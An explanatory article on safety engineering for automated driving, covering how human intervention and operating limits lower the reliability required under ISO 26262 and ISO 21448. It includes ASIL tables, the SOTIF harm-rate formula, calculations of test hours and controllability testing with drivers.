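# Trading component reliability against human intervention and operating limits in safety engineering

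## Reliability targets and the two ways to lower them

Safety engineering aims to limit harm to people. How reliable a component must be depends on that limit and on what can keep the component's failure from injuring someone. Engineers can let the same component fail more often if a person can step in before anyone is hurt, or if the machine runs only where its failures are rare or do little damage. Designers of cars, aircraft, process plants and medical software all make this trade-off.

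Automated lane centring, for example, steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. Sensors find the lane markings, a control unit compares the car's position with the path it should follow, and the steering corrects the difference. Suppose the control unit loses power on a dry, straight road and lane centring stops without warning. A driver who is watching the road takes the wheel and comes to no harm, but if the driver is looking at a phone, the car can hit a barrier or oncoming traffic.

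*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) assessed the sudden loss of lane centering for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. It used the car industry's Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which grade how rigorously a manufacturer must develop a function, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The same failure of the same component was graded B where the design keeps the driver engaged and D where the driver may have stopped watching. A safety credit is a reduction in required reliability that a safety argument claims for a person or an operating limit. Here, the credit for an attentive driver lowers the required grade from D to B.

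One of the five hazards in the assessment, steering too far, stayed at D even with an engaged driver. The analysts assumed no limit on the steering force the function could apply, which probably explains the grade. A driver can more easily resume steering when the function stops than correct a sudden swerve. The analysts treated the inattentive driver as a separate case because drivers had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual, so an instruction to watch the road was not enough by itself to justify a lower grade.

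### Harm, hazard, risk and reliability

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the standard includes only those caused by a malfunction. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Korean-language glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces these definitions. It is useful to add a broader term, hazardous behaviour, for anything the machine does or fails to do that can lead to injury, whether or not something has broken.

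Reliability is a component's ability to keep doing its job under stated conditions for a stated time. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, cite two common measures. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the observation time, and the mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures. A unit that fails four times in 2,000 hours has a failure rate of 0.002 per hour and a mean time between failures of 500 hours.

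Neither number measures the risk to people. A lane-centring unit that switches itself off once a week is unreliable, but it may still be safe if the driver is alert. A unit that follows old road markings into a barrier is dangerous even if it never breaks down.

A system can be considered safe even if it sometimes hurts people. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a safe system as one that keeps injury and loss of life below a tolerable level. Engineers can quantify this level as a tolerable rate, the highest frequency of a given harm, per hour or per kilometre, that society accepts. The goal of ISO 26262 is instead the absence of "unreasonable risk", which, as Becker and colleagues point out, still leaves some risk. Regulators now use similar language. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New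 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The January draft required such systems to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

A failed component injures someone only if the failure produces hazardous behaviour, the machine is in a situation where that behaviour could hurt someone, and the people involved don't react in time to avoid the harm. Engineers call the second condition exposure, and they call people's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time controllability. Human intervention affects only controllability, while operating limits can also affect other factors. A fair-weather rule makes some failures rarer, a ban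 on roads with pedestrians lowers exposure, and a low speed limit makes injuries less severe and gives everyone more time to react.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Faults and functional insufficiencies both cause hazardous behaviour, and the car industry covers them in separate standards. A fault is a failure in a part, such as a loose wire, a flipped memory cell or a program crash. A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a part that is working as built, such as a camera's inability to produce a clear image in fog.

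The current edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The withdrawn first edition, ISO (2011), more explicitly excluded the nominal performance of systems such as adaptive cruise control, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers that performance under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In the SOTIF process, as Kuwajima and colleagues describe it, developers look for scenarios that can trigger an unsafe action, called triggering conditions, and then modify the system to deal with them. The same function can need both analyses. Two years after the lane-centring assessment, three members of its team, Becker, Brewer and Yount, published *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020), a SOTIF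 study of these manoeuvres on motorways.

The difference between faults and functional insufficiencies matters for both human intervention and operating limits. A broken camera can often trigger a warning, but a working camera that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has no fault to report, so the person expected to intervene may get no warning. The rate of functional insufficiencies also depends heavily on where the machine operates. Fog can't cause failures in a car that is never driven in fog, whereas a loose wire can fail anywhere. This is much of the reason operating limits are appealing, but it also makes the failure rate hard to determine. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that the variety of pedestrians (young, old, carrying bags or umbrellas) makes it difficult even to define a pedestrian detector's function precisely, and that a slight change in the input can change the output drastically.

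The other option is always to improve the component. For software that learns from data, this has diminishing returns, because accuracy gets harder to raise as it approaches 100 per cent. The same paper therefore recommends rule-based safeguards around the model and redundant components of different kinds.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A machine's response to a fault depends on whether it can safely switch off. A fail-safe system detects any single fault and moves to a safe state, often by switching off. Two controllers can be enough for this. Each computes the steering command, and if they disagree, the function shuts down because the system can't tell which one is right. A fail-operational system detects the first fault and keeps its essential functions running. One common design has three controllers that vote, so the system can ignore one that disagrees with the other two.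 After losing one controller, the system may be only fail-safe against the next fault.

The redundancy has to extend from the computers to the wheels. If a single steering motor carries out every command, one fault in that motor ends lane centring, no matter how many computers vote on the commands. Becker and colleagues suggest that braking the wheels on one side, which turns the car, could serve as a backup.

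Redundant components help only if they do not all fail together. A common cause failure is the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors are wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the error.

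Taking credit for human intervention lets a manufacturer leave out hardware. For lane centring, a fail-safe design is generally enough if the driver is attentive, because "off" is then a safe state. Without an attentive driver, switching off is itself the hazardous behaviour. Of the safe states that Becker and colleagues list, immediate disengagement is available only to systems with an engaged driver. The others need a period of notice, or a way for the car to slow down and stop while still steering.

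### Automation levels, operating domains and the minimal risk condition

The car industry uses the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) to describe which driving tasks fall to the human and which to the automated system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | When the system cannot continue | Operating conditions |
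|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The scale covers only sustained control. Lane centring is at least Level 1 because it steers all the time. Lane keeping assistance that nudges the car back when it drifts towards the line is outside the scale.

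At Levels 1 and 2 the driver supervises, which means watching the machine continuously while it works and correcting it without being asked. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control within a stated time. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after giving this signal. From Level 4 up, the system needs no driver within its permitted conditions. A driverless car may still get remote assistance, which is advice sent over a network by a person outside the car. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane until a remote assistant identifies it as an empty bag.

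An automation level records what the manufacturer intended, and nobody can measure it on the road. Under the standard, a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. The level therefore shows what human intervention a design relies on, but not whether the human will provide it. Thieme and colleagues report an earlier workshop's view that such levels probably oversimplify the human role at the higher end, where people may have less to do but the remaining tasks can demand more attention.

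The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. An ODD can specify road types, speeds, weather, time of day and area, and the system is within it only when all of those conditions hold. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A narrow ODD can make a high level of automation fairly easy. For example, airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. ODDs can also reflect business considerations such as revenue, so the existence of a limit is not evidence that it improves safety.

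The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might park on the hard shoulder or just stop in its lane. At Level 3 the driver may have to bring the vehicle to this state, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do so alone. The wording varies. According to a summary by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 amendment to the UN rules replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

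### The argument for human intervention

A safety argument that lets a component fail more often because a person is there to catch the failures needs five premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. Enough time remains to act.
3. The person knows what to do.
4. The controls work.
5. The person does not tend to fail just when the machine does.

A supervisor has to spot trouble unaided, while someone waiting for a takeover request only has to notice the request. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which nobody has to watch. Extra time does not help a person who has not noticed the problem. Thieme and colleagues recount a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict her path correctly or slow down. The design relied on the operator to take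 over, but the operator was looking at her phone. It is also uncertain how much time is enough. Studies cited by Becker and colleagues put a distracted driver's response anywhere from 0.7 seconds, for a first steering movement after an alert, to about ten seconds, for attention to return to the road. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in ten.

Knowing what to do involves more than taking the wheel, since a Level 3 driver may have to judge within seconds whether the car can still be driven or should stop. The premise that the driver has working controls is easy to overlook because it concerns other parts of the car. An unintended swerve may get a milder grade when the brakes cause it than when the steering does, because the driver can still correct it with the steering wheel. Some driverless designs have no wheel or pedals, so Becker and colleagues gave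 no credit for human control at Levels 4 and 5.

The fifth premise concerns the human version of common cause failure, in which the machine and the person fail for the same reason, as when fog blinds both the camera and the driver. Engineers who multiply the machine's probability of failing by the person's assume that the two failures are independent. If they are not, the product can be far too low.

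### The argument for operating limits

Restricting where and when a machine runs can earn a credit too, on four premises:

1. Engineers can name the dangerous conditions in advance.
2. The machine is safer inside the limits than outside them.
3. The system or a person detects in time that the machine is leaving them.
4. A safe action is available at that moment.

Operating conditions on open roads are hard to specify. Kuwajima and colleagues call the types of roads, traffic lights and road users uncountable, and when they wrote there was no standard way to define an operating environment.

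The second premise does not always hold, because a limit can lower one risk while raising another. For example, an invented specification in the same paper requires a detector to recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent by night, but 80 per cent of vehicles by day and 85 per cent by night. If a car that just meets this specification were driven only by day, it would miss a smaller share of pedestrians but a larger share of vehicles.

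Some operating limits are easier to detect than others. A car can compare its position with a map and block automated driving outside the permitted area, which is known as geofencing. Weather limits are harder to detect. Thieme and colleagues give the example of rain heavy enough to take a Level 4 car outside its ODD by hindering its perception. The car has to detect this condition with the same sensors that the rain is degrading, and then stop safely.

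Stopping may not be safe either. In San Francisco in June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis halted in the middle of a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, and the cars were inside their ODD, but Thieme and colleagues conclude that a plain stop is not always the safest way to fail. Blocking an ambulance, for example, could have led to harm. At Level 3, the system can usually only ask the person to take over, so the argument for operating limits also depends on all five premises about the person.

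## Calculating how far the target falls

Car engineers have two ways of calculating how much a safety credit relaxes the target for a component. For faults, ISO 26262 has a table that turns classes of severity, exposure and controllability into an ASIL. For functional insufficiencies, an annex to ISO 21448 gives a method for calculating the permitted number of hazardous behaviours per hour from probabilities.

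### The ASIL table

Analysts start with a hazard, such as the car leaving its lane, and go through the situations in which it could arise, such as driving at high speed on a motorway. For each situation they judge how often a vehicle is in it, how badly a crash would injure people, and how easily those people could avoid the crash. Each judgement becomes a class. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) reproduce the classes in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a companion to the lane-centring study:

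| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
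| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The analysts then look up the ASIL for each situation and assign the hazard the strictest grade. QM (quality management) means that ordinary engineering practice is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
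| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The result is QM if the sum is lower or if any class is zero.

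The last row shows the credit for human intervention. For a hazard that can kill (S3) in a common situation (E4), the grade falls from D to C to B as controllability improves from C3 to C1. It falls by the same steps if the hazard stays uncontrollable (C3) but the situation gets rarer, from E4 to E3 to E2. The two credits add up, so a hazard with S3, E2 and C1 ends at QM. As Becker and colleagues point out, a grade lowered in this way does not mean the hazard is less severe. It reflects only that people are rarely exposed to the hazard or can usually avoid it.

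Adding class numbers works because the exposure and controllability classes are roughly logarithmic. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, by Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee, explains that each class differs from the next by an order of magnitude. E3, for example, covers situations that take up 1 to 10 per cent of operating time, and C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. Adding class numbers is therefore like multiplying probabilities. Severity measures how bad the injury is, but the table treats one severity class as equivalent to a tenfold change in exposure.

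The classes leave a lot to judgement. The definition of C2 doesn't specify which drivers make up the 90 per cent, or how often "usually" is. Exposure also depends on the place. The same article notes that a driver is much more likely to meet black ice on a bridge in Manitoba than on one in Florida. Moving one class up or down changes the ASIL by one grade, so a borderline judgement about drivers can decide whether a component needs ASIL C or D.

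The table may change, because ISO has marked the 2018 part that contains it for revision. ISO has also already sent its members a draft third edition of the part on software for comment.

### What an ASIL demands

Engineers assign an ASIL first to a safety goal, such as keeping the car in its lane, and then to the components that have to achieve it. A component that serves several goals takes the strictest of their ASILs. The requirements for each ASIL differ between hardware and software.

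Hardware fails at random as parts age or radiation flips a bit, so engineers can measure its failure rate and budget for it. The usual unit is the FIT, which is one failure in a billion hours. According to Schildbach, the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) for ASIL D and 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) for ASIL B and C. If a control unit in an ASIL D function uses 3 FIT, the sensors, wiring and other hardware share the remaining 7.

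Software does not wear out, but a bug is in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Engineers call such failures systematic, and only a design change removes them. Running two independently written versions side by side is a weak defence because, as Schildbach notes, separate teams tend to make the same mistakes.

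For software, the ASIL therefore determines how rigorously the manufacturer must specify, write, review and test the program. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, notes that no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted. The industry relies instead on development processes that worked in past projects.

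This is why an ASIL is not itself a failure rate, although people often read it as one. Some of the confusion comes from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. Its Safety Integrity Levels do correspond to rates. For example, a component at level 3 in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that whether a level stands for a range of failure rates depends on the standard. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists ASILs next to the levels of other industries by approximate failures per hour, with D at 10⁻⁸, C and B at 10⁻⁷ and A at 10⁻⁶, and the strictest aviation level at 10⁻⁹. The list is useful for comparison, but its figures for D, C and B are the same as the hardware targets, and they are little help in predicting how often an ASIL D program will fail.

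How far the target falls depends on which target is meant. Suppose an attentive driver brings a function from D down to B. The hardware may then fail ten times as often, with the whole increase coming in the step from D to C, since C and B share a target. The permitted incident rate rises a hundredfold if the manufacturer wants to skip the normal process and reuse a component because of its record in the field. Schildbach gives the permitted rates for this "proven in use" argument as 1 FIT for D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. Newly written software has no numerical target, so the lower level makes the development work less demanding instead.

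Schildbach also argues that the failure rates in ISO 26262 are generally too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles. In his view, these rates are goals for the development process, and finished systems fail far less often.

Without a driver, only the C3 column of the table normally applies. Ratings in that column still range from QM to ASIL D depending on severity and exposure, so the Electronic Design article goes too far in concluding that every safety-related component of a driverless car would need ASIL D. The manufacturer loses the reduction of one or two grades that a driver's reactions could have justified.

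### The ISO 21448 formula

ISO 26262 works by finding errors and removing them, which is a poor fit for a camera or a neural network that will always make some mistakes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within 1 metre. Engineers can improve the system, but enough testing will always find cases where it fails the requirement, so they need to know how many failures are acceptable.

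The calculation starts from a tolerable rate of harm, which often comes from accident statistics. In an invented example from the BMW framework, human drivers on the relevant roads cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An automated system has to stay below this rate, and the framework adds a safety factor.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, analyse the formula in the annex that connects this rate to the behaviour of the car:

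tolerable harm rate = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe)

Take a car that drifts out of its lane. P(exposed) is the probability that, when it drifts, there is something to hit. P(not controlled) is the probability that nobody then prevents the collision. P(severe) is the probability that the collision causes injuries as bad as those the tolerable rate refers to. Dividing by the three probabilities gives the permitted rate:

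rate of hazardous behaviour = tolerable harm rate ÷ (P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe))

Suppose that the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour and each probability is 0.1. One drift in a thousand then leads to the harm in question, so the car may drift at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If no one can intervene, P(not controlled) is 1 and one drift in a hundred leads to harm. The permitted rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in a million hours, which is a tenth of the rate permitted when a person can intervene.

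The size of the credit depends on how often the person fails. If the person prevents half of the collisions, the credit is a factor of two. If they prevent 99 per cent, it is a factor of 100. Small errors near the top of the scale therefore have large effects. If an analyst assumes that drivers prevent 99 per cent of collisions but they actually prevent 95 per cent, the car will cause five times as much harm as the analyst allowed for.

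Some hazardous behaviour can happen only when the system must respond to traffic, for example when another car cuts in. For such cases, Werling and colleagues multiply the rate of the situation by the probability that the system mishandles it. Suppose cars cut in closely once every ten hours, and the probabilities of a collision and of a severe injury are both 0.1. At a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the system may then mishandle one cut-in in 100,000. The requirement is now a probability per event instead of a rate per hour.

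Manufacturers can also use both standards on a single function. In another example from the BMW framework, a lane-keeping system could steer too hard for any driver to hold the car. A simple limiter on the steering force prevents this, and because the hazard is uncontrollable, the limiter needs ASIL D. It does not need to recognise lanes, so it is fairly easy to build and check. Gentler departures from the lane are left to the driver. These are rated C1 for controllability, which according to the framework usually leads to QM, but C1 is not enough on its own, since the table gives ASIL B for C1 with S3 and E4. The lane-keeping software then only has to meet a failure rate under ISO 21448, such as one failure in 1,000 hours. This division does not work at Level 3, because the driver is no longer there to correct the gentler errors at once, so the demands fall on the perception software.

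### Test hours

A permitted rate is useful only if the manufacturer can show that the car meets it. The simplest method is to drive for a long time without any hazardous behaviour. If such behaviour occurs independently and at a constant average rate R, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−R × t). The test should be long enough that a car with an unacceptable rate would rarely get through it by luck. Setting that chance to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for t gives:

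failure-free test time = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ permitted rate

At 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3. The car must therefore drive for about three times the permitted average interval. In the worked example, removing the person raises the test time from about 300,000 hours to 3 million:

| Share of collisions the person prevents | P(not controlled) | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free test hours |
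|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million |
| None | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |

A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving eight hours a day for 300 days a year, accumulates 240,000 hours a year. At that rate, 300,000 hours would take 15 months and 3 million would take more than 12 years.

These are minimum times. A car that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without an event, and even a car ten times better has only a 74 per cent chance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that after a failure the manufacturer cannot keep extending the test until the average meets the target, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. The tester can decide beforehand to allow one event,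 but in the worked example this lengthens the test from 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

The required confidence level is also a choice, because ISO 21448 does not set one, according to the same paper. At 99 per cent, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6 and the test takes about 50 per cent longer. Schildbach notes that, strictly speaking, the manufacturer may not change the system during the test. Developers who update their software every few months would never finish a 12-year test of one version.

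### Criticisms of the formula

Besides making three main criticisms of the annex, Putze and colleagues point out that the formula is only an example. The binding clauses of ISO 21448 allow a manufacturer to assess every risk qualitatively, and they leave exposure out of the initial assessment, which depends only on whether severity and controllability are zero.

The first criticism is that the probabilities leave out some conditions. In the annex, the probability of severe harm depends only on the loss of control. It should also depend on what the car did and the situation it was in, since drifting into a barrier and drifting into oncoming traffic cause different injuries. Controllability has the same problem if analysts average it over all driving. Suppose it is foggy for 10 per cent of driving time, and drivers fail to correct a drift 5 per cent of the time in clear weather and 55 per cent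 of the time in fog. On average they fail 10 per cent of the time, as in the worked example. But if fog also makes the camera less reliable, so that 80 per cent of drifts happen in fog, drivers will fail to correct 45 per cent of them. The permitted rate then falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Exposure can be misestimated in a similar way. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, distinguish conditions that affect what the sensors receive from conditions that make a behaviour dangerous. An obstacle in the road does both. A car can overlook a pedestrian only when one is present, so P(exposed) is close to 1 for this kind of error. An analyst who counts overlooked pedestrians per hour of driving and then takes further credit because pedestrians are rare has counted their rarity twice.

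The annex also deals with one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car might fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, or it might see the ice fall and swerve badly. Either can end with the ice hitting the car and injuring its passengers. If ten behaviours can cause the same injury and each is allowed the whole tolerable rate, the total harm can be ten times the limit. If the limit were divided equally, each behaviour would be allowed a tenth of the rate and would need ten times as much failure-free test time, though one long drive could test all of them at once.

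Their replacement adds up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E, meaning the moment when the hazard meets a situation in which it can do harm:

P(harm) ≤ sum of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(harm given E, B and T)

The sum is an upper limit because it may count an accident twice if two combinations occur together. The limit holds only if every accident comes from a combination that the analysts have identified. This is a big assumption for an open road, and the argument for operating limits depends on it too.

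The third criticism is that the annex takes the three probabilities as known from field data, as if they were the same for any car. But an automated car affects its own exposure. One that drives mostly on motorways, or works only in traffic jams, will spend more time behind trucks than the average car. Figures collected from human drivers may therefore be wrong for it, and Putze and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer needs to validate each probability for the system in question, or at least justify not doing so.

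### How much testing the formula saves

Without the formula, a manufacturer would have to assume that every hazardous behaviour causes harm and test directly against the tolerable rate. At 10⁻⁸ per hour and 95 per cent confidence, this would take 300 million hours, or 1,250 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The three probabilities of 0.1 together cut the time by a factor of 1,000, and the driver contributes a factor of 10 to that reduction.

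Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing road tests, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They rated this one well because its effect is easy to quantify, it needs no further research before use, and testers don't need to know how the system works inside. Their main reservation was that the result is less valid if the analysis ignores dependencies between the terms. They describe the ratings as subjective, and their view that testers don't need to know the system's inner workings probably fits emergency braking better than automated driving. An emergency brake acts rarely and doesn't control where the car goes, whereas they acknowledge that a system in continuous control can strongly influence the situations it encounters.

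The paper also notes that the formula gives no confidence levels for the three probabilities. The authors think this may be acceptable, since many established safety benchmarks have none either, but the effect can be large. In the worked example, the 95 per cent confidence applies only to the rate of hazardous behaviour that the test measures. If each of the three probabilities were really 0.2 instead of 0.1, a car that exactly met its permitted rate would cause eight times the tolerable harm, and the road test would not reveal this.

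When there is no driver to intervene, manufacturers can try to recover the lost factor by testing components separately. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate the individual failure probabilities at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, and the probability that at least two sensors fail together at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The hundredfold reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, so a common cause such as heavy rain could eliminate much of it.

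Betschinske and colleagues found that none of the ten approaches could fully replace road testing. For example, simulations are not yet realistic enough, and the researchers found no specific threshold for how many scenarios are enough in scenario-based tests. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as a current Level 2 system. The formula implies that it needs more, because the driver may be looking elsewhere at Level 3, which raises P(not controlled). Applying the Level 2 method to higher levels gives a test distance that the paper calls infeasible. A manufacturer that follows the draft will therefore need evidence other than road tests to support much of its claimed failure rate.

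## Controllability: when a person can be counted on to avert harm

A person averts harm only if they notice the problem, have enough time, know what to do and have controls that work. ISO 26262 combines these four conditions into one judgement, the controllability class, which represents the share of people who would succeed. A high share is hard to reach because each person must meet all four conditions. If 97 per cent of drivers meet each one, only 89 per cent meet them all, which is too few for any credit in the ASIL table.

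### The share of people behind each class

An annex to ISO 26262 gives a share for three of the four classes, along with example situations:

| Class | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general (no figure) | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | 99 per cent or more | The driver's seat moves while the car is in motion |
| C2 | 90 to 99 per cent | The headlights fail at speed on an unlit road |
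| C3 | Less than 90 per cent | The driver's airbag goes off at high speed |

C3 includes hazards that 89 per cent of drivers could handle as well as hazards that nobody could. A hazard that only a bare majority could handle is therefore C3, although Automotive IQ's *Car safety* describes C2 as meaning that most drivers could act to prevent injury. The examples help with familiar faults. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) points out that the standard is less clear about how to build the evidence for rating other faults.

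### Testing with ordinary drivers

The most direct evidence comes from exposing ordinary drivers to the hazard without telling them when it will happen. Engineers choose a situation, decide what counts as success (such as staying out of the next lane) and trigger the fault in a simulator, on a test track or in traffic. EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a European industry code of practice for automated driving, covers controllability together with customer clinics (trials with members of the public).

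Suppose that a share p of all drivers can control the hazard. The chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. If this chance is below 5 per cent, a test without failures rules out that value of p at 95 per cent confidence. The lowest share still consistent with the result is therefore:

share supported = 0.05^(1/n)

| Drivers tested, all successful | Share supported at 95 per cent confidence |
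|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The annex to ISO 26262 suggests testing 20 drivers per situation, but says that 20 successes demonstrate a controllability of only about 85 per cent, below the 90 per cent that defines C2. For C1, it says a test may not be feasible because it would need so many people. Manufacturers therefore rely on expert judgement for this class, which allows the largest reduction, from ASIL D to ASIL B.

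Small tests can also reject good designs. If 95 per cent of all drivers can control a hazard, a group of 29 will all succeed only 23 per cent of the time. To allow for one failure and still show that 90 per cent of drivers can control the hazard, a manufacturer needs 46 drivers, and it has to choose this design before the test.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW test of sudden steering errors. Twenty drivers in Phoenix, Arizona, used a simulated hands-free system on a highway, at a recommended 65 to 70 mph. Eight used Level 2 systems several times a month, and the other twelve had never used one. A safety driver in the passenger seat, who had a separate set of pedals, twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with an urgent warning and then without any warning.

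The researchers had usable video of 18 drivers, all of whom steered back into the lane. Their reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 13 to 45 metres, and they reacted faster when warned. Several put a wheel over the lane marking. Some steered so strongly that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car, but only after the driver had reacted. The researchers counted all of these cases as controlled, though some might not count under a stricter definition of success.

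Eighteen successes out of 18 support a share of about 85 per cent, so the test would not establish C2 by itself. Each person experienced two drifts, but the sample is still 18 drivers, because someone who reacts quickly once will probably do so again. The conditions were also favourable. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was in the way, and small steering movements were enough to override the system. The result is good evidence that attentive drivers have time to correct a gentle drift, but it doesn't show that drivers will stay attentive, which gets harder the longer they supervise a system that works well.

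Interviews after the drive showed that drivers can respond correctly without knowing that they are responsible for the driving. Eight of the 18 drivers believed that the system was responsible, and seven of those eight were new to such systems. All eight still grabbed the wheel. Pulling a drifting car back is a reflex for anyone who drives, so a driver can do it without understanding the automation. Drivers cannot rely on such a reflex when they have to diagnose the failure first.

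### Other road users

Controllability can depend on people other than the driver. The standard's definition, as Brewer and colleagues quote it, refers to the reactions of "the persons involved", possibly with outside help, and these people can include passengers and anyone near the car. If a car brakes hard for no reason, its driver may have no time to act, and whether there is a collision depends on the driver behind.

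*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a narrower definition that mentions only the driver. It argues that the classes assume an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. The paper proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the system's own ability to fall back safely and the ability of people outside the car to anticipate what it will do. The wider definition already leaves room for the second. However, a manufacturer can't train pedestrians or warn them that a fault has occurred, and a child or someone with poor eyesight may not be able to get out of the way, so credit for their reactions needs separate evidence.

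### The lane-centring study

The US Department of Transportation's study of lane centring shows how much difference it makes to assume an attentive driver. Becker and colleagues analysed the lane-centring function. Brewer and colleagues combined the results with analyses of three systems that can carry out its commands or operate alongside it in the car: electric power steering, steer-by-wire and hydraulic brakes. All four were generic designs rather than particular products.

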